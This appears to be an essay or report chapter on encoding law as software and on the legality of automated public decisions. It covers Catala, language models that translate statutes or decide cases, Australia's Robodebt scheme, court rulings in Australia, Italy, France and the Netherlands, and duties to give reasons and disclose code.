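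Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) tested the Catala language on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. They compared its output with that of OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits, and found a case where the two disagreed because OpenFisca had left out a rule that exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. Such a comparison is useful even if both programs are wrong, because a disagreement gives people a reason to check the statute.

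Housing benefit was harder. It goes to more than 5.5 million recipients and costs about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). Without access to the agency's source code, the team rebuilt the calculation from the text of the law and interviewed the ministry officials who write it. They found three types of small choice that developers make without anyone noticing, which they called imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They also found that mistakes in the published legal texts were a normal part of the work, so programmers sometimes have to code a provision that its drafters got wrong.

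Catala has yet to replace a major government system. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits agency and one with the tax authority. The tax authority has gone further with a related project, Mlang, which modernises its existing tax program instead of starting again from the statute. When *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* appeared, the authority was officially moving its production system to Mlang. Mlang's designers checked it against the authority's private, lawyer-written tests, and Bae reports that it passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. Those tests show that Mlang applies the law as the tax authority interprets it, but a taxpayer may still dispute that interpretation.

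### Language models that write the code

Language models can now do much of the coding, though the programs they write do not always run. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, produced syntactically valid Catala code 88.8 per cent of the time. Even a program that runs without errors can be based on a misreading of the statute.

While the Australian researchers compared how their coders wrote the rules, *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares the results the rules give. Nine language models turned each of ten EU provisions into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and similar operators. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched up conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A program then searched each pair of trees for every combination of facts on which their results differed. Of the 304 pairs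 with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one combination.

Some disagreements came from plain errors. One model, for example, misread a rule about who has to prove that a contract term was individually negotiated. Others came from ambiguity in the law. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' trees banned a system intended for police use, and four allowed it. The models split over the grammar of the exception, which legal commentators also dispute. A more capable model would make fewer errors of the first sort, but where the legislature had left a question open, it could only choose a side or flag the problem.

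The models were given only the text of each provision, without the official guidance or case law that a lawyer would look up, so the test probably overstates how much they would disagree in practice. But it detects only differences, so it misses any error that two models share.

Agreeing on the terms first helps, as it did in Australia. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had language models generate 95 decision models from the Dutch Environment and Planning Act and compared them with versions made by hand. Telling the language model which inputs and outputs to use raised the structural similarity by 37 to 54 per cent. But decision models with a similar structure did not always reach the same outcomes.

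Another approach is to correct the code against known answers. In *Law And Order* (2026), models write the code for each cell of a US tax form. The system runs the code on completed returns, compares every cell with the correct figure, and has the code corrected where they differ. This again raises the programmer's problem of who supplies the correct figures.

### Checking code against real decisions

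Bae tried to solve that problem with records other people had made. South Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms tax, finance and procurement benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program to apply the legal test and ran it on 10,901 annual reports from 1,677 companies.

South Korea replaced the test in 2015, but a transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A coder working only from the main text of the decree would miss this clause. Without it, the program's results matched 83 to 86 per cent of the companies' reports for 2015 to 2017. Adding the clause and a related rule on grace periods raised this to 89 to 90 per cent.

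The clause also contains an ambiguous sentence. Firms that outgrow the ordinary limits normally get a three-year grace period, but the clause excludes protected firms from it. This could mean that they cannot have the grace period while protected, or that they can never have it. Bae found no court ruling or official interpretation on the point, and coded the stricter reading. The two readings gave different results in 189 yearly reports; 130 fitted the stricter reading and 59 fitted the other. If Bae had written test cases to match the program, as the council's programmer did, either reading would have passed.

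These records show how companies understood the law, so a widespread misunderstanding would look like a correct reading. A court could still prefer the interpretation that fitted only 59 reports. The records also have to be independent of the program. If the council tests its new software against refusals that its old software produced, it may carry over the old mistakes.

Bae also had four language models write the rule as a program, using different selections of the relevant law. No selection worked best for all four models. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help less when Bae graded the programs against the companies' reports than against Bae's own reading of the law. This suggests that graders who rely on their own interpretation can overstate how well such programs work.

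A smaller study in the same paper examines a vague standard. German hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they do enough of them, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast that it will reach the minimum if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34 to 64 per cent. Bae concludes that such a judgement cannot be encoded. A threshold fitted to the first year's decisions would have given the wrong result in many later cases.

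### Language models that decide the case

With a language model, no programmer has to turn "a reasonable time" into a number. The council could give the model subsection 2 and the tenant's letter about her brother, and ask it to decide.

The best-known test of models as judges reuses an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same materials to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Sympathy had influenced the human judges, at least at the margins.

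The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Eric Posner described a later experiment. Judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Some courts apply a fixed rule, such as using the law of the place where an accident happened, and others apply a standard, such as using the law of the place most closely connected to the case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models followed the law every time under both rules and standards. But the experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, and a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

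*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly disregarded the law. Requiring the models to give reasons made little difference. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

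So one sentence in the council's instructions to a model could determine the outcome of every borderline claim. Whoever writes that sentence makes housing policy, as the programmer did when he chose twelve months.

The choice of model may matter just as much. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time, although every model correctly identified when a breach would be profitable. When asked to act as the client's lawyer, Opus 4.1 advised a breach more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and giving business advice differs from judging a case, but a gap of 96 percentage points is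 hard to dismiss.

A council that uses a single model may therefore treat tenants more consistently than one that relies on many officials, but two councils with different models may treat identical tenants differently. AI companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may balance law and fairness better. But a council that upgrades its model may then apply subsection 2 differently, even though parliament has not amended it. Variation among human judges is also useful, because higher courts can see from conflicting decisions where the law is unclear.

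Combining code with a language model might limit these problems. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes such a system for a Dutch rule that can undo transactions harmful to creditors in an insolvency. The rule's structure is written by hand in Catala, and a language model interprets only the vague terms, using past court rulings. For the tenant, ordinary code would do the arithmetic and a model would assess whether the repayment period was reasonable. An officer could then see which part of the result depended on judgement.

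### Drafting statutes for software

Under Rules as Code, a government can publish official code for a statute that parliament has already passed, but supporters would prefer drafters, policy officials and programmers to write the text and the code together. A New Zealand government team tried writing them together in 2018. Had the tenant's provision been written this way, its drafters would have had to discuss 31 January before parliament voted.

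Denmark instead changes how it writes laws, which does not require it to publish any code. In January 2018 all the parties in its parliament agreed that new laws should be *digital-ready*, and since that July ministries have had to assess whether public bodies could administer a proposed law digitally. Under the guiding principles, laws should have simple, clear rules, objective criteria that allow automated processing, and common definitions so that agencies can reuse one another's data. A digital-ready subsection 2 might exempt "a loan under a written agreement to repay within twelve months", and subsection 1 might use the tax authority's definition of income.

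Coding a law early can expose mistakes while they are still easy to fix. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that translating part of the US tax code into logic revealed an inconsistency. The language model made many errors in the first draft and needed repeated correction, but a drafting office could take the time to do this. Officials could also run a coded bill on thousands of sample households before the vote to find out who would lose money.

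People outside government benefit as well. In 2014, a French government team launched Mes Aides, an online simulator that let residents estimate which benefits they could get. It was meant to address unclaimed benefits, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022), and became part of a broader platform in 2020 after disputes within government over authority. The tenant could enter her income into such a tool with and without the loan, and see that she lost the benefit because of the loan.

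Critics worry about a "rule of tech", in which legislators ask what the software can handle instead of what the law should be. A minister might drop an exception for family loans because the council's supplier says it would cost too much to program. If parliament votes on code as well as text, few members will be able to read the code. The digital-ready version of subsection 2 also excludes the tenant's brother, who wrote nothing down, and no official can interpret it more generously to help her. People with informal arrangements and irregular incomes are especially likely to need such discretion.

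This objection is strong where officials consider each case, but weaker where they would have replaced the standard with a number anyway. An agency with thousands of claims will probably adopt a working rule for "a reasonable time", in internal guidance or in its software, and it is better for parliament to debate a twelve-month limit in public than for a programmer to choose it alone. Parliament could also combine a fixed limit with the standard by exempting written loans of up to twelve months automatically and sending the others to an officer, who would apply the original standard. This is still compatible with digital administration if the council employs enough officers.

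### When text and code conflict

Suppose the government publishes an official coded version of the original subsection 2 that includes the programmer's twelve-month limit. The tenant agrees in writing to repay her brother in fourteen months, which a tribunal would consider reasonable. She would be ineligible under the code even though the text of the subsection entitles her to the benefit.

The usual view is that the text of the statute, rather than the code, is binding, because Parliament enacted it, people can read it, and courts have the authority to interpret it. In Australia, only the courts can conclusively decide what a statute means, so even an agency's official code is just one interpretation. The courts also rule only on actual disputes, so coders cannot ask them beforehand whether their interpretation is right.

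In practice the tenant gets whatever the code produces. The council's reading applies by default, and to challenge it she has to notice the difference, find subsection 2 and appeal.

Parliament could avoid choosing between the text and the code by giving them equal force. Canada does this with the English and French versions of its federal statutes, and when they differ, its courts look for a meaning that both can bear. That method would nearly always favour code over text. If the text allows "a reasonable time" and the code sets twelve months, only twelve months fits both, so the programmer's choice would become law.

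A better rule is that the text prevails, but the government cannot penalise anyone who relied on the official code. If the code is stricter than the text, the council owes the tenant arrears. If the code is more generous, the council can correct her future payments but not reclaim past ones. The High Court similarly let the Home Office correct its mistake in FD's eVisa but protected him from the consequences of relying on it. The government would also have to keep every past version of the code, so that the tenant could prove what it told her in March. The people able to fix mistakes in the code would then have to pay for them.

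## Authority to automate a decision

A council whose program copies the income limit exactly may still lack the authority to let the program refuse anyone. Legality requires every exercise of public power to have a basis in law and stay within it. To automate a decision, the council therefore needs the power to make that decision, permission to hand that power to a machine, and a lawful way to set and later change the machine's rule.

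The housing statute gives the council the power to grant or refuse benefit, so the tenant is unlikely to win by disputing that power. It is less certain that the council may use a program to make the decision. Common-law courts presume that a body must itself use the powers parliament gives it. They let ministers act through their officials, but a program is not an official. Legislatures can remove the doubt with an express clause. For example, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats each decision as the head's own.

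That clause settles who is responsible for the decision, but not which rule the program may apply. The rule was at fault in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

### The machine's rule and the single decision

Normally, a legislature passes an act, the executive fills in the detail with its own rules, and officials decide individual cases. In *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, Hofmann (2021) describes automated decision-making software as quasi rule-making because it usually replaces or supplements the executive's rules. The software also produces decisions about individuals.

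An automated decision can be wrong because of the data entered or because of the program's rule. An officer might mistype a tenant's wage into a program whose rule is correct. Or the program might count every loan as income, so that each refusal follows the rule but many are wrong for the same reason. A program with no legal basis can also reach the right result, for instance by refusing someone who earns £5,000 a month.

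EU law limits how much of a rule a legislature may leave to software. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, only law may limit a right, and people must be able to find and understand that law. Hofmann concludes that code cannot qualify as law, because it is often proprietary and only specialists can read it. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, find the same idea in the EU Court of Justice's ruling on Poland's challenge to a directive that pushed online platforms to filter uploads for copyright breaches. The Court held that legislation must set clear and precise rules for such filtering, and that this need is "all the greater where the interference stems from an automated process".

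### How Robodebt worked

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into it in 2022 and 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it wrote to the person and asked her to explain online. If she did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. For each fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the system recorded an overpayment. The department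 then demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty, and could take it from her current benefit or her tax refund, or send debt collectors.

Officers had long compared the two sets of records to pick out about 20,000 files a year. They then checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and it accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion that the government hoped to save through the wider budget package. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaged earnings.

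### A debt from nothing

The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefit for all of them.

To see what averaging does to her, take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn A$100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that:

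benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100), but never more than 500 or less than 0

Her income while on benefit was zero, so the department rightly paid her A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the formula allows her only A$50, so the system treats A$450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

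Now suppose a man earned the same amount in the other half of the year, while he was claiming benefit, and hid it.

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000, undeclared |
| Earnings in each other fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Annual figure from the employer | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| What the person really owes | A$0 | A$6,500 |
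| Debt by averaging, before penalty | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

An honest claimant and a dishonest one can have the same annual figure. Officers had previously used the figure as a reason to ask questions, and it is a good one, but it does not show that anyone owes anything. Averaging is safe only when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

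### The missing legal basis

In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that the statute required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft cabinet submission stated that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change.

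Parliament could have tried to authorise averaging, but the bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. It would also have failed Fuller's requirement that law be prospective. Instead, the department in substance amended the Social Security Act and presented the change as a new process.

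The scheme therefore passed two of the three tests of legality and failed the third. The department had the power to recover real debts, and section 6A allowed it to use computers, but it had no power to replace the statute's test of income with its own. Applying the department's test by hand was just as unlawful, and some officers did so in 2015, in a manual version of the scheme that relied on the same tax data. Automation allowed the department to apply the unlawful test to far more people.

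Several institutions then had a chance to stop it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017. Officials first gave him new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed them, they handed over the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His April report found that the system's rules accurately captured the legislation's requirements, and ministers cited this finding for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

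In a number of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department recalculated those debts but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal's first-level decisions were not public. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the departments never asked for a final version.

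Two people then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt using other evidence, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case before the court ruled on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaged data alone.

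### Refunds, settlements and findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November, on the day the trial was due to start. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement the following June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. It was worth A$112 million including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) noted in an article for the law firm Clayton Utz, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, that almost a third of the group received no payment.

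The first class action had relied on unjust enrichment and negligence. Later, the Royal Commission's evidence about what officials knew supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting without power or do not care whether they are. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026, Beach (2026) set aside the original settlement and approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

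Individuals have faced fewer consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

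### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian taxpayer tried to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and in December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the letter before it was sent.

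In 2018 the Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it by an outward act. The letter was an outward act with no conclusion behind it, so it was not a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to reflect how governments now make decisions, including by methods that involve no human thought at the time.

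The majority's view works tolerably well for a clerical slip, since otherwise any misprint could bind the state. But it becomes dangerous when no human is meant to reach a conclusion. If the council's program approves the tenant's benefit and she signs a lease relying on it, the council could later say it had never made a decision. She might also struggle to challenge a refusal, because Australia's main judicial review statute applies to "decisions". The English High Court treated FD, who had relied on a mistaken eVisa, more favourably.

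Clauses like section 6A avoid the difficulty by deeming the program's output to be the official's decision. They also raise the question of which decisions a legislature should hand over. FeedBagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* quotes a 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme that expressly allowed automation where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The bill thus authorised a computer to do the part of a decision that the majority in *Pintarich* thought only a person could do. It doesn't explain what it would mean for a program to be "satisfied" that someone needs a wheelchair. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that Parliament passed a bill on the scheme that August amid government denials about automation.

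### Italy and France

After a 2015 school reform known as *Buona Scuola*, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some were sent to distant provinces despite their rankings and preferences, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of them. It treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act, a general rule that people had made and merely expressed in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to exercise any discretion when it designed the software, and judges could review the software as they would any other rule.

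In December 2019 the same court held that an agency needs no special permission to use an algorithm. It treated the algorithm as a way of organising the procedure, and the statute that gave the ministry its power still governed the choice. The court required that people be able to know how the algorithm works, that the decision remain attributable to the body that holds the power, and that this body be able to check the result. It also saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, although the April judgment had seemed to do so.

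This approach is more useful to a teacher or a tenant than the Australian majority's, because she can challenge the rule that produced her letter without having to show a mental process behind it. Its weakness is that the ministry can decide for itself to automate, and a court will check whether it met the conditions only if someone sues.

France requires the legislature to authorise automation in advance. A 2018 data protection law allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators complained to the Constitutional Council that the government would be giving up its rule-making power to algorithms. In June 2018 the Council rejected the complaint, because the law allowed an algorithm to apply only the law in force, using criteria the public body had fixed beforehand.

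The Council also required a public body to control the system and its development well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system dealt with her case. An algorithm therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The judges thus allowed a system that has learned from data, provided it does not go on changing unsupervised while it decides cases.

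The EU Court of Justice used similar words in a case about Belgium's use of airline passenger data, ruling out "self-learning systems" that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann consider this remark inessential to the judgment. They read it as excluding only technology that prevents people from reviewing a decision by leaving them without information about the data and criteria behind it. The French limit is easier to apply because an agency can usually establish whether a system changed without its approval, while people may argue indefinitely about how much information a review needs.

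An ordinary language model does not revise itself between claims. But if the council uses the model over the internet and the supplier replaces it overnight, the council has not approved the new model. The French objection to self-learning programs then applies equally to changes made by the supplier's engineers.

### When an update changes the rule

A software update never formally changes the law, because only a legislature, or someone it has authorised, can do that. Galetta and Hofmann insist that code is not law even where it functions like administrative rules. In practice, though, some updates change what people receive under the law.

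| Update | Example at the council | Effect on the rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A programmer restores an exception for loans that the program had left out | Returns it to the statute |
| New statute | Parliament raises the income limit and a programmer enters the new figure | Follows a change that parliament made |
| New reading | The longest "reasonable time" to repay a loan falls from twelve months to six | Changes who qualifies under the same statute |
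| New model | The supplier replaces the model that judges repayment periods | May change who qualifies, though nobody wrote a new rule |

The council should treat the third and fourth kinds as rule-making. Someone with the power to interpret the scheme should approve the new reading, publish it and give it a starting date, as they would for a change in written guidance. If the statute rules out a six-month limit, internal approval cannot make the limit lawful.

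An agency that releases updates every week does not need to hold a consultation over each one. Before a release, the council could run the old and new versions on the same thousand past claims and look at the claims whose outcome changes. A member of staff would trace each difference to an amended statute, a repaired error or a new choice, and only the new choices would need approval. The sample will miss rare cases, which is another reason to keep old versions.

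European courts have already moved towards requiring this. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the surveillance of communications data, the EU Court of Justice said that a system's models, criteria and databases should be regularly re-examined. Hofmann derives a duty of continuous oversight from this ruling. The Italian Council of State expected the administration to keep testing and updating its algorithms. Neither court said that a named official must approve every significant update, though that seems a natural next step.

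The department would have caught the problem with Robodebt within a day if it had run the old and new processes on the same few hundred files. It would have seen that income averaging produced debts that disappeared once an officer checked the payslips.

### The case for ordinary public law

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, thinks existing law can cope with automation. In his chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Synergies and Safeguards* (2023), he argues that automation suits the purposes of administrative law rather well. That law developed because legislatures have to hand power to thousands of officials, who may ignore their instructions, serve their own interests or come under the influence of the industries they regulate. A program carries out the objective its designers set. The designers have to state that objective mathematically, and a mathematical statement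 is far more exact than the "intelligible principle" that the US constitution requires when Congress delegates power.

Coglianese also denies that an agency must explain every step its algorithm takes. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat at the wrong temperature doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. An agency could similarly describe the type of algorithm and its objective, and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaced. The agency must still implement the system responsibly, in his view, and he doesn't think courts should always defer.

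Galetta and Hofmann make a European version of the argument. Legislation must define in advance what an automated system may do, and the agency using it must take account of all the relevant facts and give reasons that a court can review. These duties already exist and apply whatever technology an agency uses. Galetta and Hofmann see little point in a rule that allows automation only where officials have no discretion, as Norway has considered. Programmers build interpretation and discretion into the software, so it is nearly impossible to separate decisions that involve discretion from those that don't.

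Robodebt supports this view more than it might seem to. The lawyers of 2014, the tribunal members and the Federal Court could all see that averaging was unlawful by reading the statute, without any new doctrine. Robodebt would also have failed Coglianese's test, because the department launched its online system without properly evaluating the pilot. His thermometer analogy helps to explain the fault. A thermometer measures the quantity that matters under the law, whereas averaging accurately calculated a number that was irrelevant under the statute.

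American law has since changed in a way that partly supports his argument. He doubted that the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, would last, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. US judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still defer to an agency on its statistics, but much less on the reading of the law built into its software.

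### Late, and one case at a time

Ordinary law took too long to work. Officials had advice against averaging before the scheme began, but they kept using averaging until November 2019. Most people who received demands had no lawyer and could not tell from the notice how the department had calculated the amount, a difficulty that also affects who has to prove what. Those who appealed and won had only their own debts recalculated.

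The fault was in the rule, but the remedy applied only to individual decisions. A tribunal that set aside one averaged debt had in effect found fault with all of them, but it could not order the department to stop averaging. An agency in this position can keep applying the rule indefinitely, as long as it settles with the few people who challenge it. The attempt to end *Masterton* by reducing the debt to zero would have given the applicant everything she could ask for while leaving the rule in place.

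Human officials can also apply an unlawful policy for years, but they do it unevenly, and some object or quietly make exceptions, so the damage grows more slowly. At 20,000 notices a week, a one-year delay means about a million notices.

Coglianese, Galetta and Hofmann could answer that this is a failure to obey the law, not a reason to make more law. Officials who misled the Ombudsman might also have lied on any new form. That is a fair warning about what legislation can achieve, and Holmes herself wrote that lasting change would depend on the will of the government of the day. There is still a case for checking the rule itself before an agency applies it to everyone, because ordinary public law provided a good norm for Robodebt but was much worse at detecting and correcting the breach.

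### The Australian reforms in late 2026

Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address that earlier stage. The Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that any legal advice on the question go to cabinet with it. Under those rules, the 2015 submission could have omitted averaging only if someone had also withheld the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigators.

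The Commission also asked the government to consider creating a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a clear route to review, and to consider setting up a body with power to audit the systems. Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

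Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make agencies disclose where they automate, give people a right to fast review, and require that humans oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them. She cites an algorithm that for most of a year made the final decisions on older people's aged care funding. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. In late November, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) still listed the bill as before parliament, with no recorded vote.

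Australia meanwhile continues to automate welfare penalties. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that the government would resume some of its most severe automated penalties the following week. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department said it was making IT changes and improving staff training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

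## Reasons and access to source code

Most people who received a Robodebt demand learned the amount but not the rule behind it. People's chance of detecting an unlawful rule depends on what the authority discloses along with the result.

An authority can give a person the legal ground for its decision, the facts it used, the logic of its system, or the code or model itself. Suppose the housing benefit tenant makes a new claim. She earns £1,300 a month, and the income limit is £1,500. In March her brother lends her £400, and she agrees in writing to repay it in exactly twelve months. The scheme ignores loans that a tenant must repay within a reasonable time, which the council interprets as twelve months or less. Her loan meets that test, but the council refuses her claim for March.

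| What she receives | In this refusal | What she can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Her income was above the limit in subsection 1 | Whether that provision applies to her |
| Facts | Wages of £1,300 and other money of £400 | Whether the £400 was income or a loan |
| Logic | The council ignores loans with a written agreement to repay within twelve months | Whether twelve months is too strict, and why her loan did not qualify |
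| Code | `months_to_repay < 12` | A mistake that affects every tenant with a twelve-month loan |

The programmer should have typed `<=`. The council described its logic honestly, but the description did not match the program. The tenant could win her own appeal by showing that she met the published test, but the council might then treat her case as a one-off, although the code shows that it is not. However, she could not learn from the code alone that the council had counted the £400, and few tenants could read the code.

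### The duty to give reasons

Many legal systems require officials to give reasons for decisions that go against someone. Article 41 of the EU Charter requires this of the EU's own administration. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and courts require them in many situations. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and must show how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute. By that standard, "your income is above the limit" is an inadequate reason once the tenant has told the council about the loan.

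Reasons help the tenant decide whether to appeal, and they give the tribunal something to review. They may also stop a bad decision, because an official who has to write down a reason may find that she doesn't have one.

In law, a reason is a justification that connects the facts to the legal test. Computer scientists usually use "explanation" to mean an account of which inputs caused the output. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that European and French legal texts use the idea of explainability in several senses. In a well-made rule-based system, justification and cause are largely the same because the program tests the conditions in the statute, but in a machine-learning system they can be quite different.

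### AERIUS and SyRI

Dutch courts faced an early version of this problem in a dispute about nitrogen pollution. Farmers who wanted to expand near protected nature areas needed permits, and provincial authorities relied on a government program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen would settle on those areas. An environmental group challenged permits for livestock farms.

In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that partly automated decisions of this kind can become a black box. If opponents cannot check what went into the calculation, they are at a disadvantage against the authority, and judges cannot properly review the result. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without being asked. For a cattle shed, these might include how much nitrogen each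 cow produces, how far from the shed the program stops counting it, and whether nitrogen from other sources will decline.

This is mostly a duty to disclose logic and facts, and it is owed to others besides the applicant. The farmers had received their permits and had nothing to complain about. A right to reasons limited to failed applicants would not have helped the environmental group.

The SyRI case went further, because the court struck down the legislation behind the system. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch public bodies combine data on matters such as work, tax, property, debts and benefits. A risk model then picked out people who might be worth investigating for fraud. The government did not notify people when the system reported them. It also kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise adapt.

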